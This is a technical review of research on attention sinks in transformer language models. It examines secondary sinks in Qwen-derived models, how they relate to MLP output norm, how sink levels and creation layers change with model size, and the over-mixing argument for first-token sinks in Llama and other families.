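Replacing a token's hidden state with an average one probably also disrupts much besides the sink, because the average no longer represents any particular token. A more specific test would swap in the state of another line break that did not become a sink. It would be more informative still to put a future sink's state into an ordinary token and see whether that token becomes a sink. Wong and colleagues report neither test. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues did exchange the processed position signals of the first two tokens, and attention to the first token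 fell to 6% of its normal level.

It is also unclear where the difference between the two groups comes from. Li and colleagues showed that a mid-text token becomes a sink if its attention output deviates far enough from the average. The attention output of a future secondary sink might deviate this far naturally, for instance if many heads at that token concentrate on a single earlier token. Wong and colleagues found that attention outputs contribute to the separation between the two groups, but did not measure how far those outputs deviate from the average.

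### Norm, sink-score and lifetime

The layer-22 MLP writes longer vectors into some tokens than into others, and those tokens become stronger and longer-lasting sinks. Let N be the length, or norm, of the MLP's output for a token. Wong and colleagues divided the secondary sink's sink-score by that of the first token in the same layer and found a log-linear relation:

secondary sink-score / first-token sink-score ≈ a + b log N

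Each doubling of N therefore raises the ratio by about the same amount. The slope b differs between layers and is steepest at layer 33. The lifetime also increases with log N, from 2 layers to 22. It rises steadily over some ranges of N and plateaus over others.

Wong and colleagues claim in the abstract that the norm "determines" the sink-score and lifetime, but their experiments show only a correlation. Tokens with a large N may differ from the rest in other ways that affect how long they remain sinks. Researchers could test the claim by multiplying the MLP's output at layer 22 by different factors and measuring the resulting sink-score and lifetime. Wong and colleagues do not report such a test.

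There is, however, a geometric reason to expect that the norm has a real effect. N affects the direction of the hidden state, which survives normalisation, because the hidden state also contains the token's ordinary content. Let M be the length of that content. If it is at right angles to the sink direction, the cosine between the hidden state and the sink direction is

N / √(N² + M²)

The cosine falls below 0.95, the threshold that Wong and colleagues use to detect sinks, when M exceeds about a third of N (calculated). If later layers keep adding ordinary content, M grows, and a token with a larger N stays above the threshold for longer. Part of the relation between norm and lifetime may therefore result from using a cosine threshold to define sinks.

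The same argument could account for the plateaus. Suppose that M is 30 in every token until layer 22 raises it to 90. Every token with N between about 92 and 273 then falls below the threshold at that layer (calculated). If all these tokens became sinks there, they would have the same lifetime and belong to the same sink level, even though some received a vector almost three times as long as others did. If M instead grew a little in each layer, their lifetimes would differ and they would be spread over many levels.

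A lifetime is a whole number of layers, so even a smooth relation between norm and lifetime would look like a staircase when plotted. A plateau is evidence of a discrete level only if it covers a wider range of norms than one of these steps. Discrete levels could also arise if the norms themselves fell into separate groups. Measuring the growth of M from layer to layer would help tell these explanations apart.

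### How a sink ends

The end of the first-token sink is the better understood case. Sun and colleagues found that one or more late blocks abruptly cancel its massive activations by adding values of about the same size and the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the MLP of layer 31 of 32. In Qwen2.5-14B, which DeepSeek used to make its 14-billion-parameter version, it happens over the last four of 48 layers.

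The longest-lived secondary sinks may end for the same reason. A sink that starts at layer 22 and lasts 22 layers reaches layer 43 or 44, depending on whether you count the layer where it starts. That is close to where the cancellation begins in Qwen2.5-14B. A sink that lasts only two layers must end in some other way, because it disappears about 20 layers earlier.

Secondary sinks may end because ordinary content gradually outweighs the sink component, as in the calculation above, or because a block in the middle of the network cancels that component. Researchers could distinguish the two by measuring the length of the hidden state along the sink direction. In the first case that length would stay the same while the cosine fell, and in the second it would shrink. Wong and colleagues report when secondary sinks end but not which of these happens.

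### The dip in the first-token sink

In the DeepSeek model, the first token's sink-score is high in the earlier layers, falls to its lowest around the middle of the network, then rises again. Secondary sinks start to appear near that low point. Wong and colleagues suggest that these sinks compensate for the weaker first-token sink. If attention that a head cannot use has to go somewhere, secondary sinks could receive it while the first token attracts less.

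The only evidence for this is that the two events occur at about the same depth. A common cause could produce both. The secondary sinks might also make the dip deeper, because any weight they gain has to come from other tokens, but they cannot explain a decline that begins before they appear.

The published counts make compensation doubtful as a general explanation. The DeepSeek model had 214 secondary sinks across the 500 solutions, so at least 286 solutions had none. Even where they occur, a first secondary sink at position 1,120 cannot affect the 1,120 tokens before it. Secondary sinks could therefore make up for the dip only for some tokens in a minority of solutions. Comparing the depth of the dip in solutions with and without secondary sinks would test the explanation, but Wong and colleagues do not report this comparison.

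In Qwen3-8B, all secondary sinks start at layer 16 of 36, but in Qwen3-14B most start at layer 9 of 40. If secondary sinks form in response to a weakening first-token sink, that weakening should come much earlier in Qwen3-14B. Under the same hypothesis, the Llama 3.1 models, which have no detected secondary sinks, should either have no comparable weakening or send the excess attention somewhere else.

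An intervention would be more decisive than any of these comparisons. Swapping in average activations already prevents many secondary sinks from forming. If secondary sinks compensate for the first token, preventing them should send some of their attention back to the first token, and weakening the first-token sink before layer 22 should produce more secondary sinks.

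## Do larger models have fewer and more regular sink levels?

The published tables support the claim about larger models for Qwen2.5 but contradict it for Qwen3, the only two general-purpose model families in which Wong and colleagues found secondary sinks at more than one size. The contradiction is uncertain because, in the largest Qwen3 models, the cosine rule selects more tokens than could plausibly act as sinks.

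### The texts and the models

Wong and colleagues gave every model the same 530 solutions to math problems, all written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Thirty were for AIME 2024 problems and 500 were for a second set. They label the second set "AIME-500" in the appendix, but in the main text they name MATH, a collection of mostly easier competition problems. If the second set came from MATH, its solutions were probably shorter, which would help explain why almost every model has fewer secondary sinks per solution in that set.

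The texts are the same for every model, so differences in the number of secondary sinks cannot come from some models writing longer solutions. But all the evidence comes from mathematics in one model's style, and the tables contain no counts for ordinary prose, code or conversation.

Of the 50 models in the tables, 38 descend from Qwen. Secondary sinks appear in 29 of those 38 and in only one of the other 12, Phi-4 (counted from the tables). The paper's text lists Qwen2, Qwen2-Math, Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, Qwen3 and QwQ as the families with secondary sinks. The tables also show them in the DeepSeek models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all of which DeepSeek made from Qwen models. Two rows under Qwen2.5-Math are probably misnamed, because they have the names of Qwen2-Math models that are listed elsewhere with different counts.

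Phi-4 has exactly one secondary sink per solution, which suggests that the sink falls on a fixed token, perhaps in the conversation template, rather than on anything in the solutions. Three related Phi-4 models have no secondary sinks. The 12 models from outside the Qwen family all have about 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the tables can't show whether the claim holds for larger models of other families.

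### Fewer levels and more sinks

In their abstract, Wong and colleagues give the examples of three sink levels in QwQ-32B and six in Qwen3-14B, which fit the claim that larger models have fewer levels. But Alibaba developed QwQ-32B from Qwen2.5-32B, so the two models differ in generation as well as size.

If "frequent" refers to the number of secondary sinks, it is a separate claim from one about the number of levels. A model with 1,000 secondary sinks has only one level if they all start at layer 20 and last five layers.

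The number of secondary sinks per AIME solution rises steeply with size in Qwen3, from 3.5 in the model with 4 billion parameters to 4.5 at 8 billion, 255 at 14 billion and 1,124 at 32 billion (calculated). In Qwen2.5 it rises from 1.1 at 7 billion to 2.9 at 14 billion, then falls to 2.4 at 32 billion. In the DeepSeek models it falls from 43 at 7 billion to 2.5 at 14 billion and 1.7 at 32 billion. The DeepSeek models differ in more than size, however, because the smallest is derived from Qwen2.5-Math and the other two from the general Qwen2.5 models.

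### Creation layers by model size

The table below gives the published sink counts and creation layers for the 30 AIME solutions. The last two columns show the effective number of creation layers, calculated from the published percentages. This number is 1 when all sinks start at the same layer. Where the three listed layers do not account for all of a model's sinks, the calculation assumes the rest started at one other layer. Spreading them over many layers would change the results by less than 0.02.

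| Model | Secondary sinks, 30 solutions | Main creation layers | Effective number, 30 solutions | Effective number, 500 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | none | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 11 (50%), 12 (50%) | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87 | 22 (100%) | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72 | 38 (99%), 40 (1%) | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | none | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 105 | 16 (100%) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
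| Qwen3-8B | 134 | 16 (100%) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7,662 | 9 (74%), 8 (14%), 38 (9%) | 1.73 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33,727 | 9 (38%), 8 (37%), 7 (23%) | 2.98 | 3.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,284 | 11 (83%), 12 (9%) | 1.44 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 75 | 22 (100%) | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52 | 38 (98%), 39 (2%) | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| QwQ-32B | 38 | 38 (97%), 40 (3%) | 1.05 | 1.09 |

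In Qwen2.5, creation layers become more concentrated with size, as Wong and colleagues claim. The effective number of creation layers falls from 2 at 7 billion parameters to almost exactly 1 at 14 and 32 billion. In Qwen3, it rises from 1 in the two smaller models to about 1.7 at 14 billion and 3 at 32 billion. The 500 solutions show the same pattern in both families.

The Qwen-Math families also go against the claim. Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the effective number rises from 1.0 to about 2.2 in Qwen2.5-Math and from 1.3 to at least 4.5 in Qwen2-Math. Of the five families with secondary sinks at two or more sizes, counting the DeepSeek models as one family, two have creation layers that become more concentrated with size and three have creation layers that become less concentrated.

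This tests only half of the claim, because a sink level also includes a lifetime, and Wong and colleagues published the lifetimes only as a plot. A single creation layer does not guarantee few levels. In the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, lifetimes vary enough to allow up to 21 levels at layer 22 alone. Lifetimes may become more regular with size even where creation layers do not.

There must be at least as many levels as creation layers, though, so the figure of six for Qwen3-14B is rather surprising. Its 7,662 sinks start at four or more layers. It could have only six levels if nearly all the sinks that start at the same layer also end at the same layer. Otherwise, Wong and colleagues must have merged similar levels or left out rare ones.

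The effective number also ignores how far apart the layers are. Qwen2.5-7B scores 2 because its sinks are split between neighbouring layers 11 and 12, but it would score the same if they were split between layers 5 and 25. If we merge neighbouring layers, the effective number is 1 in Qwen2.5-7B and close to 1 in the two larger Qwen2.5 models. In Qwen3-32B it drops from 3 to about 1.04. In Qwen3-14B it drops only to between 1.2 and 1.3, mainly because some of that model's sinks start at layer 38. Merging removes most of the size effect in both families, whether the effective number previously rose or fell with size.

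### Thirty-eight sinks against thousands

Unequal sample sizes affect the abstract's two examples, because Qwen3-14B has about 200 times as many secondary sinks as QwQ-32B. A level with 1% of a model's sinks would contain about 77 tokens in Qwen3-14B, but a random sample of 38 sinks would miss that level about 68% of the time (calculated).

Sample size is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If we drew 38 sinks at random from Qwen3-14B, they would still come from about four creation layers on average, compared with two in QwQ-32B. This calculation assumes that sinks are independent, but they all come from the same 30 solutions, and several sinks in one solution may have a common cause. The effective sample may therefore be smaller than the number of sinks.

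It is also unclear which tokens the six levels in Qwen3-14B describe. Wong and colleagues list the tokens on which secondary sinks most often fall. For this model, line breaks and spaces each account for 19.87%, the digit "1" for 13.91%, and four other tokens for smaller shares. The smallest total that fits all seven percentages is 151 sinks (calculated). A total of 7,662 is a much less natural fit, since two pairs of tokens would need to have the same share by coincidence. A total of 151 would mean about five sinks per AIME solution instead of 255.

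The list may therefore come from different texts than the main tables, or from a stricter selection of tokens. The figures for Qwen2-7B also suggest this, because the list gives the digit "1" a share of 5.28%, which is impossible with the 7 or 20 secondary sinks that the main tables report for that model. If Wong and colleagues also counted levels on a stricter selection, the six levels come from a much smaller group of sinks than the 7,662 in the table.

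### Are the tokens in the largest Qwen3 models really sinks?

Qwen3-32B averages 1,124 flagged tokens per AIME solution. If a token attends to all 1,124, each receives at most 0.09% of its attention on average, even if the first token receives none. In a text of 10,000 tokens, an even spread would give each token 0.01%. The flagged tokens could still receive several times an even share, but they cannot each receive a large part of the attention.

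Most of them may be tokens whose hidden states resemble the first token's but which each attract little attention, as in the repeated-token texts of Gu and colleagues.

These tokens also start at unusual depths for secondary sinks. In Qwen3-32B, 98% of them start at layers 7 to 9 of 64, just after the primary sink at layer 6. In Qwen3-14B, most start at layers 8 and 9 of 40. The 9% that start at layer 38 have almost no layers left to draw attention in. According to Sun and colleagues, the last layer of Qwen3-14B cancels the first token's massive activations.

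Between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the number of secondary sinks grows abruptly, by a factor of 57, and the main creation layer moves from 16 to 9. This looks more like a second phenomenon than a gradual effect of size. Qwen3-14B may still have ordinary secondary sinks in its middle layers, because about 210 (calculated) of its flagged tokens start outside the three layers the table lists. That is about seven per solution, compared with 4.5 in Qwen3-8B.

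If so, Qwen3 is weaker evidence against the claim than its effective numbers suggest. Someone could check this by recounting the levels using only the flagged tokens whose sink-scores are well above those of ordinary tokens. Until then, Qwen3 neither supports the claim nor firmly refutes it.

### Models with the same parent

QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model and Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B were all trained from the weights of the base model Qwen2.5-32B. In all four models, nearly every secondary sink starts at layer 38. Because of their shared origin, they are better treated as one case than as four separate confirmations that larger models have a single characteristic layer. Qwen2.5-14B, its instruction-tuned version and the DeepSeek model made from it, where the layer is 22, are also better treated as one case.

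The 29 Qwen-derived models with secondary sinks derive from about ten pre-trained models. Only seven of those are relevant to the trend in general-purpose families, three in Qwen2.5 and four in Qwen3. With so few cases, a single unusual model can reverse the apparent effect of size.

The agreement between related models still suggests that the creation layer is largely in place by the end of pre-training and that later training doesn't easily move it. The layer stayed where it was when DeepSeek trained its models on worked-out reasoning and when Alibaba trained QwQ-32B for reasoning. The share of sinks at each layer can shift, however. Qwen2.5-7B splits its sinks evenly between layers 11 and 12, while its instruction-tuned version has 43% at layer 11 and 57% at layer 12.

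### Evidence from other research groups

No independent count of sink levels appears to exist. The clearest effect of size in Wong and colleagues' tables is on whether a model has secondary sinks at all. In Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models derived from Qwen, every model with at least 4 billion parameters has them, and no model below 2 billion does except the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-Math models, which have hundreds or thousands.

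Research on images found a similar difference between small and medium-sized models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) examined ten vision-language models, which turn an image into tokens and process them together with text. It counted an image token as a sink if the token received at least 100 times an even share of the attention within the image and lay outside the object the question was about. At most 1% of an image's tokens can meet the first condition at once, so this rule could not flag a tenth of the input, as the cosine rule would if it found 1,124 sinks in a text of 10,000 tokens.

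In the layer where the effect was strongest, these sinks received 12% of the attention within the image in Qwen3-VL-2B, 73% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 66% in Qwen3-VL-8B. In InternVL3.5, which also contains a Qwen3 language model, they received 8% at 2 billion parameters and 24% at 8 billion. They received only 2% in InternVL3-8B, which has the same vision component as InternVL3.5-8B but a Qwen2.5 language model.

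Secondary sinks in text and strong sinks in images thus both become prominent in Qwen3 between roughly 2 and 4 billion parameters, although the researchers used different rules to find them. The image results show no steady growth above that range, since the 4-billion-parameter model has a slightly higher share than the 8-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues also found that image sinks held 76% of the attention within the image in Pixtral-12B, which uses a Mistral language model, so strong sinks away from the first token are not confined to Qwen. The main results concern the layer where image sinks are strongest. They do not give each sink's creation layer and lifetime, so they do not test whether sink levels become fewer or more regular.

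Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, analysed the weights of 12 released models and found an unusual group of very small weights in Qwen's early MLPs. Much of this group came from neurons whose weights are all small. Qwen's MLPs may therefore differ from those of other families in ways that matter for sinks. However, the study does not bear on the claim about model size, and because Ding's method uses only the stored weights and does not run the models, it cannot show where a sink starts.

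### Four meanings of "deterministic"

Calling a creation layer deterministic could mean that all of a model's secondary sinks start there, or that they start there whatever the input. It could also mean that retraining the model from scratch would give the same layer, or that we could predict the layer for a model size nobody has examined. A layer can be deterministic in one of these senses without being so in the others.

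The tables most directly measure agreement between tokens. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are perfectly regular in this respect, with every secondary sink in both sets of solutions at layer 16. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B are almost as regular. Qwen3-32B is the least regular of the general-purpose Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, at least when neighbouring layers count as different.

We can check agreement between inputs by comparing the 30 solutions with the 500. The main creation layer is the same in both sets for nearly every model, except that the top two layers swap places in Qwen3-32B. The less common layers vary more. In the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 22% of secondary sinks start at layer 4 in the larger set, but at most 8% do in the smaller one. Both sets consist of math solutions by the same model, so this is a weak test of agreement between inputs.

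Other tests of the first token used a wider range of inputs. Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B common-sense questions, math problems, logic problems and open-ended texts, ranging from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. The first token's massive activations appeared at the same layer every time. *Before Attention Sinks Form* reports a larger test that measured attention directly, using 500 Wikipedia passages, each cut to 256 tokens. In Qwen3-8B, the first-token sink formed at layer 7 for 499 of the passages. In Qwen2.5-7B, it formed for 429, always at layer 4, and did not reach the threshold for the other 71.

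GLM-Z1-32B was much less regular on the same passages. When *Before Attention Sinks Form* required a sink to last at least two consecutive layers, the sink started at layer 7 in 260 passages, layer 6 in 100, layer 16 in 71, layer 11 in 66 and layer 12 in 3. The effective number of starting layers is therefore 2.9, compared with 1.0 for the two smaller Qwen models (calculated). In a smaller test with 50 short prompts, GLM-4-32B, which is the same size, showed only limited variation. Greater size does not by itself make the starting layer of a first-token sink more regular.

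Models that share a parent cannot show whether a second training run would produce the same layer. To find out, researchers would need to train the same architecture on the same data several times from different random starting weights, then compare the creation layers of the secondary sinks. Wong and colleagues examined only released models. The nearest evidence concerns the first token in two models of about 1 billion parameters. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked how many heads in each layer direct their attention to the first token during training. In Pythia 1B, such heads first appeared about 2% of the way through training, in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14 at once. In OLMo 1B, they first appeared at layer 4, after 0.33% of training, and layer 2 had none until training was about half complete.

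Two models of similar size can develop sinks in different places and at different times. But Pythia and OLMo differ in architecture and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the random starting weights. The comparison is also about where sinks first appear during training, which may not be the layer where a sink starts in the finished model.

The published creation layers allow a rough test of whether the layer where secondary sinks start in a smaller model predicts where they start in a larger one. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 layers, and their secondary sinks start at layer 16. The same relative depth would be layer 18 in the 40-layer Qwen3-14B and layer 28 in the 64-layer Qwen3-32B, but the main creation layer is actually 9 in Qwen3-14B and 7 to 9 in Qwen3-32B. In Qwen2.5, scaling from the 7-billion-parameter model gives about layer 20 for the 14-billion-parameter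 model, fairly close to the actual layer 22, and about layer 26 for the 32-billion-parameter model, where the actual layer is 38.

No simple adjustment would work for both families, because creation layers are relatively deeper in larger Qwen2.5 models and relatively shallower in larger Qwen3 models. If the early tokens in the large Qwen3 models turn out not to be sinks, Qwen3 might fit a rule after all, but that rule would still differ from a constant relative depth in Qwen2.5.

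The strength of massive activations follows model size more closely than the creation layers of secondary sinks. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that the largest activations grow with model size in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. The first token's starting layer also varies less between models than that of secondary sinks. Sun and colleagues found that the first token's massive activations arise in the same MLP in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, although the main creation layer of secondary sinks differs by seven layers between the two models.

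## Does the first-token sink change predictably with model size?

In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token rises with model size. Measurements in other model families show no steady rise, and the layer where the sink starts depends more on the family than on the number of parameters. There is still a theoretical reason to expect stronger sinks in larger models.

### The over-mixing argument

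Attention heads average the values of many tokens. Repeated averaging loses detail, so in a deep network different tokens can end up with nearly the same hidden state. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing and connect two forms of it. In rank collapse, the hidden states of all tokens approach their common average as the network gets deeper. In representational collapse, when a text ends with the same token twice, the hidden states of the two copies become almost identical as the preceding text grows. Rank collapse implies representational collapse, but not the other way round.

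A sink slows the mixing of information between tokens, because when a head gives nearly all its attention weight to the first token, its output hardly depends on any other token. The first token's value vector is also usually short, so the head adds little to the hidden state.

To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues consider a small change in the starting vector of token i and ask how much it can change the hidden state of a later token j after L layers. The change can take many paths. It might pass from token i to token k in the first layer and from k to j in the second, or stay at the same token for a layer. They prove that

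change in token j / change in token i ≤ C^L × (sum over all paths from i to j of w_1 × w_2 × … × w_L)

Each w is the attention weight that the receiving token gives to the sending token in one step of a path, summed over all heads in the layer. If the path stays at the same token, w also includes 1 for the old hidden state, which carries over. The constant C comes from the layer that can amplify a change the most.

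This example changes token 1 of a three-token text in a model with one head per layer. If every token spreads its attention evenly, the sum over paths from token 1 to token 2 is 0.94 after two layers and 80 after ten. If tokens 1 and 2 instead give 90% of their attention to token 0 and spread the rest evenly, the sums fall to 0.11 and 0.96 (calculated). Ten layers with a sink therefore have about the same sum as two layers without one.

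Size should matter because, in the formula, every extra layer adds a step to each path and every extra head adds weight to each step. To keep the sum down, a larger model has to put more of its attention on a token that has no changes to pass on. The first token is a good candidate because it is often the same marker in every text and the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting it.

### From the bound to a prediction

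An upper bound limits how far a change can spread, but the actual effect may be much smaller. Summed over all starting tokens, the products in the formula equal (H + 1)^L for a model with L layers of H heads. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, that is about 4 × 10^48, even before multiplying by C^L (calculated). A bound this high rules out almost nothing, and a model could stay far below it without sinks, for instance if its weight matrices were small or the contributions of different heads cancelled out.

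The proof also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would change them. It ignores normalisation, which makes a block less sensitive to a change of a given size when the hidden state has a large norm.

The prediction about longer texts follows less directly from the formula than the one about depth. A longer text has more paths, but each token's weights still add up to one per head, so a typical path has less weight and the total remains (H + 1)^L. Barbero and colleagues also draw on a proof by Veličković and colleagues that attention cannot stay concentrated on a few tokens once texts become long enough. It spreads out, which increases mixing.

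Even if sinks limit mixing and are useful for that reason, this wouldn't show that training produces them for that purpose. Barbero and colleagues therefore looked for the effect in trained models. In Gemma 7B, they changed "greatest" to "best" in a short passage about Shakespeare and tracked how the change spread through the network. It spread much more when they removed the start-of-text marker.

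However, removing the marker may disturb much more than the sink. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models in which the marker always came first. Without it, one such model's sink rate fell from 91% to nearly zero, but its prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the model had largely stopped working. If Gemma reacts similarly, that damage could explain the wider spread.

### Sink rates in Llama 3.1

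Barbero and colleagues tested the effect of size by comparing three Llama 3.1 models, assuming that their training was as similar as could be expected for models of such different sizes. They ran the first 64 tokens of 170 texts from varied sources through each model and measured the sink rate at a threshold of 0.8. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink rate | Heads below the threshold | Heads below the threshold, per layer |
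|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% | 553 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% | 1,357 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% | 3,501 | 28 |

As model size increases, the share of heads below the threshold falls from 54% to 22%, but their number grows more than sixfold. These heads do not attend almost entirely to the first token, though some may still give it half of their attention or more.

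Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the number of heads per layer doubles from 32 to 64, while the number below the threshold stays at about 17, so on average all the additional heads in a layer are sinks. At 405 billion parameters, a layer has 128 heads and 28 of them are below the threshold, so some of the additional heads are not sinks.

The direction of the trend agrees with the over-mixing argument, but three models are too few to establish a rule, and the rise slows sharply. If the sink rate had kept rising by the same amount with each doubling of size, it would have reached about 96% in the largest model. If the share of heads below the threshold had instead kept shrinking by the same factor, the rate would have been about 85% (calculated). The actual rate was 78%, well below both forecasts. The formula cannot help choose between such curves because it does not predict the sink rate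 from model size. These models also cannot show whether depth or the number of heads matters more, because both increase together.

At a threshold of 0.3, nearly every head in LLaMA3-8B already counts as a sink, so that count has almost no room to grow. The rise at a threshold of 0.8 is therefore better described as sinks getting stronger than as sinks spreading to heads that had none.

Barbero and colleagues also noticed that sinks are weaker in the middle layers of the Llama models than elsewhere. If this holds for Llama 3.1 8B, where Wong and colleagues detected no secondary sinks, the first-token sink can weaken in the middle layers without secondary sinks compensating for it.

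### Longer training contexts

The evidence on context length comes from a controlled experiment in which Barbero and colleagues trained Llama-style models of about 120 million parameters that differed in the length of the texts they saw during training. Every model processed 5 billion tokens in total and the same number per training step, so models with shorter contexts saw more texts.

Models trained with contexts of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks. With longer contexts, sinks generally developed faster and ended up stronger, until the effect levelled off. The models were all the same size, so context length can change the sink rate by itself.

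The finding applies to the texts used in training, but longer test texts tend to lower the measured sink rate. The Llama test found strong sinks using only 64 tokens, too few for length to cause much over-mixing. The sinks evidently developed during training and appear on short texts too.

All the models in the experiment had similar prediction losses. Barbero and colleagues take this as a hint that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training capable models on long contexts. But their experiment varied the context length and observed the sinks, so it supports the claim that longer contexts encourage sinks, not that models need them. Testing whether models need sinks would require training a long-context model that cannot form them and seeing whether it does worse.

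### Small models and other families

A model does not have to be large to have a first-token sink, though its size can affect how strong the sink is. Gu and colleagues reported in 2024 that sinks occur even in small language models. Barbero and colleagues found a sink rate of 65%, at a threshold of 0.3, in a model with 120 million parameters trained on texts of 2,048 tokens.

Two further families, both of vision-language models, allow a comparison across sizes. The growth that Zhang and colleagues found between 2 and 4 billion parameters was in sinks on image tokens. The share of the question's attention that goes to the first token of the prompt does not grow with model size. The table gives their main figure for this share, an average over several layers, before and after they edited the keys of image sinks so that these tokens no longer attracted attention.

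| Model | First token's share of the question's attention | Average over several layers | The same average without image sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 75% | 63% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 69% | 54% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% | 57% | 67% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 77% | 65% | 65% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65% | 44% | 65% |

In the first two columns, the smallest model of each family has the highest share. The last column suggests that this is because the larger models have strong image sinks that take attention away from the first token. When those sinks are gone, most of that attention returns to the first token, and all five models have shares between 63% and 68%. So measuring only the first token can make sinks seem weaker in a larger model when they are just spread over more tokens.

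These figures do not contradict the Llama result. The models differ in size by at most a factor of four, compared with fifty in Llama 3.1, and a share of attention can stay constant while the number of heads above 0.8 changes. But the figures do not show that the Llama trend holds in other families.

In Gemma-4, the strongest sink in the text is a marker just after the first token. Its share of attention is 22% in the smallest model, 21% in the next and 10% in the 12-billion-parameter version. The family is hard to compare with the others because most Gemma-4 layers use a sliding window that prevents the question from attending to this marker.

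Li Hengyu (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator*, measured something closer to over-mixing itself. The study removes the part of a head's attention-weight matrix that sends everything to the first token, then calculates how large a difference between tokens could become if the matrix were applied repeatedly. It compares the result with that of a shuffled version, in which each token keeps the same weights but at random positions. A head that scores below its shuffled version is damped, meaning it amplifies differences less than chance would predict.

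Damped heads make up 125 of 144 in GPT-2 small, 330 of 384 in Pythia-410m and 1,021 of 1,024 in Llama-3-8B. Li Hengyu also describes the damping as deepening with scale. The median head's score is 34% of its shuffled version's in GPT-2, 31% in Pythia and 22% in Llama (calculated from the published logarithms). But the three models differ in family, normalisation and position encoding as well as size, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences is responsible.

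Two Pythia models give better evidence. The median head's score is 65% of its shuffled version's score in Pythia-160m and 31% in Pythia-410m. The study also identifies 19 damped sink heads in the smaller model and 213 in the larger, or about 13% and 55% of each model's heads (calculated).

Damping also depends on the model family. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m are similar in size, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, but their medians are 34% and 65%. That gap is almost as large as the one between the two Pythia models. Larger size seems to strengthen damping within Pythia, but predicting a model's damping from its size would also require knowing its family. The most strongly damped heads tend to be sinks, but damping and the sink rate are different measures.

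### Where the sink starts

The starting layer of the first-token sink changes with size in some families, but in jumps. The tables of Wong and colleagues list the layer at which primary sinks appear:

| Family | Under 2B | 4B | 7B or 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 2 | – | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek models derived from Qwen | 2 | – | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| QwQ | – | – | – | – | 1 |

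In Qwen3, the sink starts at layer 2 in the two small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and at layer 6 in every larger one. Because Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and Qwen3-4B has 36, layer 6 is only 9% of the way through the 32B model but 17% of the way through the 4B model (calculated).

The starting layer differs considerably between model families at similar sizes. It is 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, 3 in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 in Qwen3-8B. It is later in the small Phi-4-mini models (layer 3) than in the much larger Phi-4 (layer 2).

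The figure for QwQ-32B is puzzling. QwQ-32B and the largest DeepSeek model in the table both derive from Qwen2.5-32B, and all three models have the same main creation layer for secondary sinks. But the first-token sink starts at layer 1 in QwQ-32B, layer 4 in the DeepSeek model and layer 5 in Qwen2.5-32B. Later training may have moved the first-token sink, or the method used to find its starting layer, which the paper does not describe, may give unstable results.

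*Before Attention Sinks Form* instead uses attention to identify the layer where the sink starts. In Qwen3-8B, the sink started at layer 3 in 10 of 50 short prompts and at layer 7 in the rest. In 500 Wikipedia texts of the same length, 64 tokens, it started at layer 7 in 456, at layer 3 in 41, at layer 2 in two and at layer 4 in one. The share of starts before layer 7 thus fell from 20% to about 9%, although the model, the measurement rule and the text length were the same.

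Wong and colleagues give one layer for the whole model, whereas the attention rule gives one for each text and requires half the heads to pass the threshold. A single head can therefore change the attention rule's result by several layers. For example, if exactly half the heads in layer 3 pass for one text and one fewer passes for another, the rule gives layer 3 for the first text but may give layer 7 for the second.

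The early sinks also formed before the massive activations, which appeared at layer 6 in all 50 short prompts. Any cutoff from 2,000 to 20,000 times the median gave the same layer. Lower cutoffs also caught moderately large values in earlier layers. The early sinks may depend on those values, but they cannot depend on the jump at layer 6.

This limits what one could forecast from massive activations. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) tracks how they develop in the Pythia models, but it looks only at hidden-state values, not attention. Even a reliable forecast of when and where massive activations emerge would not have explained the 10 early sinks in Qwen3-8B.

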